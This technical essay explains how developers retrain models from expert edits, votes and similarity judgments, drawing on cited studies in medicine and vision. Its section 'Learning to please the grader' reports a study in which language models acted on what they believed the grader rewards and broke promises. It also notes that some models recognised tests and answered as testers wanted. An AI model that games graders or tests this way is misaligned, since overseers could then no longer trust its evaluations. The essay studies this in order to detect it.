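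Another study gives better evidence that the reward model learned something about quality. A second model produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI-written drafts, and the reward model picked the best version of each. Nine experienced writers ranked this pick against the original draft and a randomly chosen edit. The reward model's picks had the best average rank (1.58, against 2.09 for the random edits and 2.26 for the drafts). Individual writers preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when the scores were nearly equal, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points. The reward model is therefore better at rejecting clearly worse drafts than at choosing between good ones.

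Developers can also train the text-writing model directly on the edits. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) distinguishes imitating the edited text from learning that it is better than the original. A common way to do the second is direct preference optimisation, which minimises

L = −log σ(β[Δ(edited) − Δ(original)])

Here Δ is how much training has raised the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a text, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start of training, Δ is 0 for both the edited text and the original, so L is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises Δ to 2 for the edited text and lowers it to −3 for the original, L falls to 0.47.

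Both approaches go wrong if an edit depends on something the model couldn't have known, because a model trained to produce the edited text learns to invent information. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical notes drafted by a commercial product from recorded consultations and then edited by clinicians. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the model's input didn't support, such as a test result nobody mentioned aloud.

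They split each edited note into separate changes, each with a single purpose, and undo those the model shouldn't learn from. They keep useful changes, such as correcting a dose the model copied wrongly, and undo additions that the input doesn't support and personal preferences such as bullet points. To test this, they had GPT-5.5 simulate edits to hospital summaries, using the clinicians' own summaries as a guide. They then trained three smaller models on the results. Training on every edit made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but added unsupported content. Training on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided adding unsupported content. Real edits may be harder to filter than simulated ones.

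Missing information should cause less trouble when experts review invented patient cases, because the reviewer sees everything the model wrote and that is all there is to know about the patient. Reviewers' personal preferences remain a problem, so developers should train only on corrections that a second geriatrician also considers necessary.

### Keeping split votes

If three of five experts accept a case, a majority vote labels it "yes", and the model trains on it as if all five had agreed. A soft label instead uses the proportion who accepted it, 0.6, as the target.

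Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy between the target t and the model's predicted probability q of "yes":

L = −[t log q + (1 − t) log(1 − q)]

With the majority label, t is 1, and the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1. With the soft label, t is 0.6, and the loss is lowest when q is also 0.6:

| Predicted probability of "yes" | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
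|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |

If three of five experts vote "yes" and two vote "no", the majority label is 1 and the soft label is 0.6, the fraction who voted "yes". For a model that predicts 0.8, training on the majority label raises the prediction, while training on the soft label lowers it. Training on the five votes as separate examples has the same effect on average as training on the soft label, so developers can preserve the disagreement without special software if they still have the individual votes.

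An individual expert can also express doubt. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), people looked at images and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of ten digits. In one version, "unsure" counted half as much as "yes", so answering "yes" to 3 and "unsure" to 8 would give a label of two thirds for 3 and one third for 8.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the spread of annotators' votes (a soft label) is a better training target than any single vote, because disagreement often reflects real differences in how people see things. The evidence that soft labels improve a model is mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained classifiers to find arguments that leave something unstated. With soft labels, the share of implicit cases found rose from 0.608 to 0.706.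 Annotators disagreed most on these cases, and majority voting had tended to label them as containing no such argument. But the two classifiers had different training objectives, so the soft labels may not explain the whole gain.

In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels changed which comments the model and the annotators agreed on more than they changed overall agreement. The resulting models were only slightly better than a simple word-counting method at predicting which comments people would disagree about. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that soft labels don't necessarily improve F1 but can make a model's probabilities better reflect people's uncertainty. That can still help in medicine, where a doctor might order another test if the model's answer has a 60% probability but start treatment if it has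 a 99% probability.

A soft label doesn't show why the experts disagreed. With only five votes, it is also a rough estimate, since the share of all experts who would accept the case could be from about 23% to 88%. Soft labels make the most sense for disagreements that remain after experts have corrected mistakes and clarified the definition.

### Matching human judgments of similarity

Developers can change which things a model represents as similar, instead of correcting its judgments one by one. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this for image models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). One ordinary classifier placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the adjustment, the lizard pictures were closer to those of other animals.

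The researchers started with data from a task in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. Choosing the car from a dog, a wolf and a car implies that the dog and the wolf are the most similar pair. A model represents each picture as a list of numbers x, and S(i, j) measures how similar it considers pictures i and j. The probability that it treats i and j as the closest pair is

q(i, j) = exp S(i, j) / [exp S(i, j) + exp S(i, k) + exp S(j, k)]

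If the dog and the wolf have a similarity of 3 and each of the other pairs has a similarity of 1, the model picks the car with a probability of about 79%.

The researchers used a large image model as the teacher. They learned a transformation, x′ = Wx + b, that brought the teacher's probabilities close to estimates of how likely people were to choose each picture, so this method also preserves human uncertainty. A penalty limited how much the transformation rearranged pictures that were already close together. The teacher then judged many new sets of three pictures, and the researchers trained other models to reproduce its answers, so they didn't have to ask people about every set.

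The researchers tested the adjusted models on new judgments from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the models' agreement with the majority choice rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. For comparison, one person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The adjusted models also did better in 32 of 40 tests that involved classifying images after seeing one example of each class.

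The gains were smaller for distinctions within a category. The adjusted models reached 59% to 63%, and the model that started out best, at 63%, didn't improve. Specialists usually care about these fine distinctions, and the people in the study judged everyday objects.

*Assessing Multimodal Chronic Wound Embeddings with Expert Triplet Agreement* (2026) tried a similar approach with specialists, who compared wounds caused by a rare genetic skin disease. General models captured some clinically relevant similarities but missed fine distinctions that the experts considered important. Adapting the models with just 53 unlabelled images brought them closer to the experts' judgments, although a gap remained. The approach may therefore be useful where there are too few patients for ordinary training.

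Similarity also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Two moles may be alike in colour but differ in diagnosis, and a dermatologist asked only to pick the odd one out could judge by either colour or diagnosis. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore such context, a problem that *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses. A precise question also helps. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), participants comparing videos were told to focus on what the people in them were doing.

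### Mistakes that retraining can miss

Training only on examples a model generates may not correct its omissions. Experts could correct every case from the earlier model that covered only seven of ten subtypes, and it might still never write about the other three. Methods that construct examples can sometimes supply what the training data lacks, but only if their generator can produce it. Bender and colleagues' method worked even when the training data contained no examples that broke the shortcut, because the generator created them. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tests, the reward model had to learn about handwritten digits missing from its training environment, and ReQueST could construct them only because the generative model had already seen all ten digits. For the three missing subtypes, developers should add real cases or cases that experts have written.

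A fix may also change what a model generates but not what it recognises, or the reverse. Chakrabarty and colleagues used the same professional edits to train one model to judge paragraphs and others to edit them. Improving the judge doesn't make another model write better until developers use the judge's scores to train that model or select from its output. A single language model can also be better at one task than the other, as the earlier tests of definitions and examples showed. For example, retraining might teach a model to write better delirium cases without making it much better at recognising delirium. Geriatricians might reject 5% of its cases instead of 30%, while the model still misses 28% of real patients with delirium, compared with 30% before.

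### Learning to please the grader

A model may also learn what its graders approve of instead of the concept they are trying to teach. The two are hard to tell apart, because both produce the same answers whenever the graders are right.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model acts on its developers' preferences or seeks the grader's approval. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that rewarded successful answers and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Training on the first set should make a model more honest if it acts only on its developers'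 preferences, and less honest if it seeks the grader's approval.

In the test task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing the job. The later version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, but only 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behavior depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewards.

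This result concerns language models trained by trial and error to score well with a grader. A skin-lesion classifier trained on a few thousand corrected images probably has no representation of a grader, though it can still learn one dermatologist's habits. The risk is greater for a capable language model that is trained repeatedly on scores from the same experts, or from a reward model that imitates them.

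More varied training examples may not remove the problem. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts its grader's preferences gets full marks on the new examples too, so training doesn't correct it. Some models also recognised the researchers' simpler tests and gave the answer they predicted the testers wanted.

### Reviewing the retrained model

Developers should therefore keep some experts and some examples out of training altogether. For the delirium model, a second review could work like this:

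1. Before training, the hospital sets aside real cases, near misses and examples of rare subtypes, and chooses at least two geriatricians whose verdicts will never become training data.
2. After training, the old and new models write cases from the same prompts, including some that didn't appear in training.
3. The new reviewers judge all these cases in random order, without knowing which model wrote them.
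4. Both models classify the real cases and near misses that the hospital set aside.
5. Developers also test related concepts, such as dementia, in case the training damaged them.

The new reviewers need to judge the old model's cases too, because they may be more lenient than the first group. Suppose they reject 20 of 100 cases from the old model and 6 of 100 from the new one. The rejection rate falls by 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 23, so the improvement is probably real but could be small.

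The test material should also come from a different source than the training material where possible. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, researchers added altered X-rays to a classifier's training data to stop it from using the direction of the X-ray as a shortcut. They then tested the classifier on images from a different generator. If they had used the same generator, the classifier might have passed by learning that generator's peculiarities. On the independent images, it relied less on the shortcut and detected the disease about as well as before.

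New reviewers can reveal that a model has learned the first group's habits, but they are less likely to catch a language model that seeks approval in general, since it would seek theirs too. To detect this, developers need a test like Højmark and colleagues', which changes what the model believes about its graders, or checks on how it behaves when it has no reason to think anyone is grading it. If developers use the new reviewers' verdicts to decide what to train next, those reviewers and the cases they judged are no longer independent, and the next review needs new ones.
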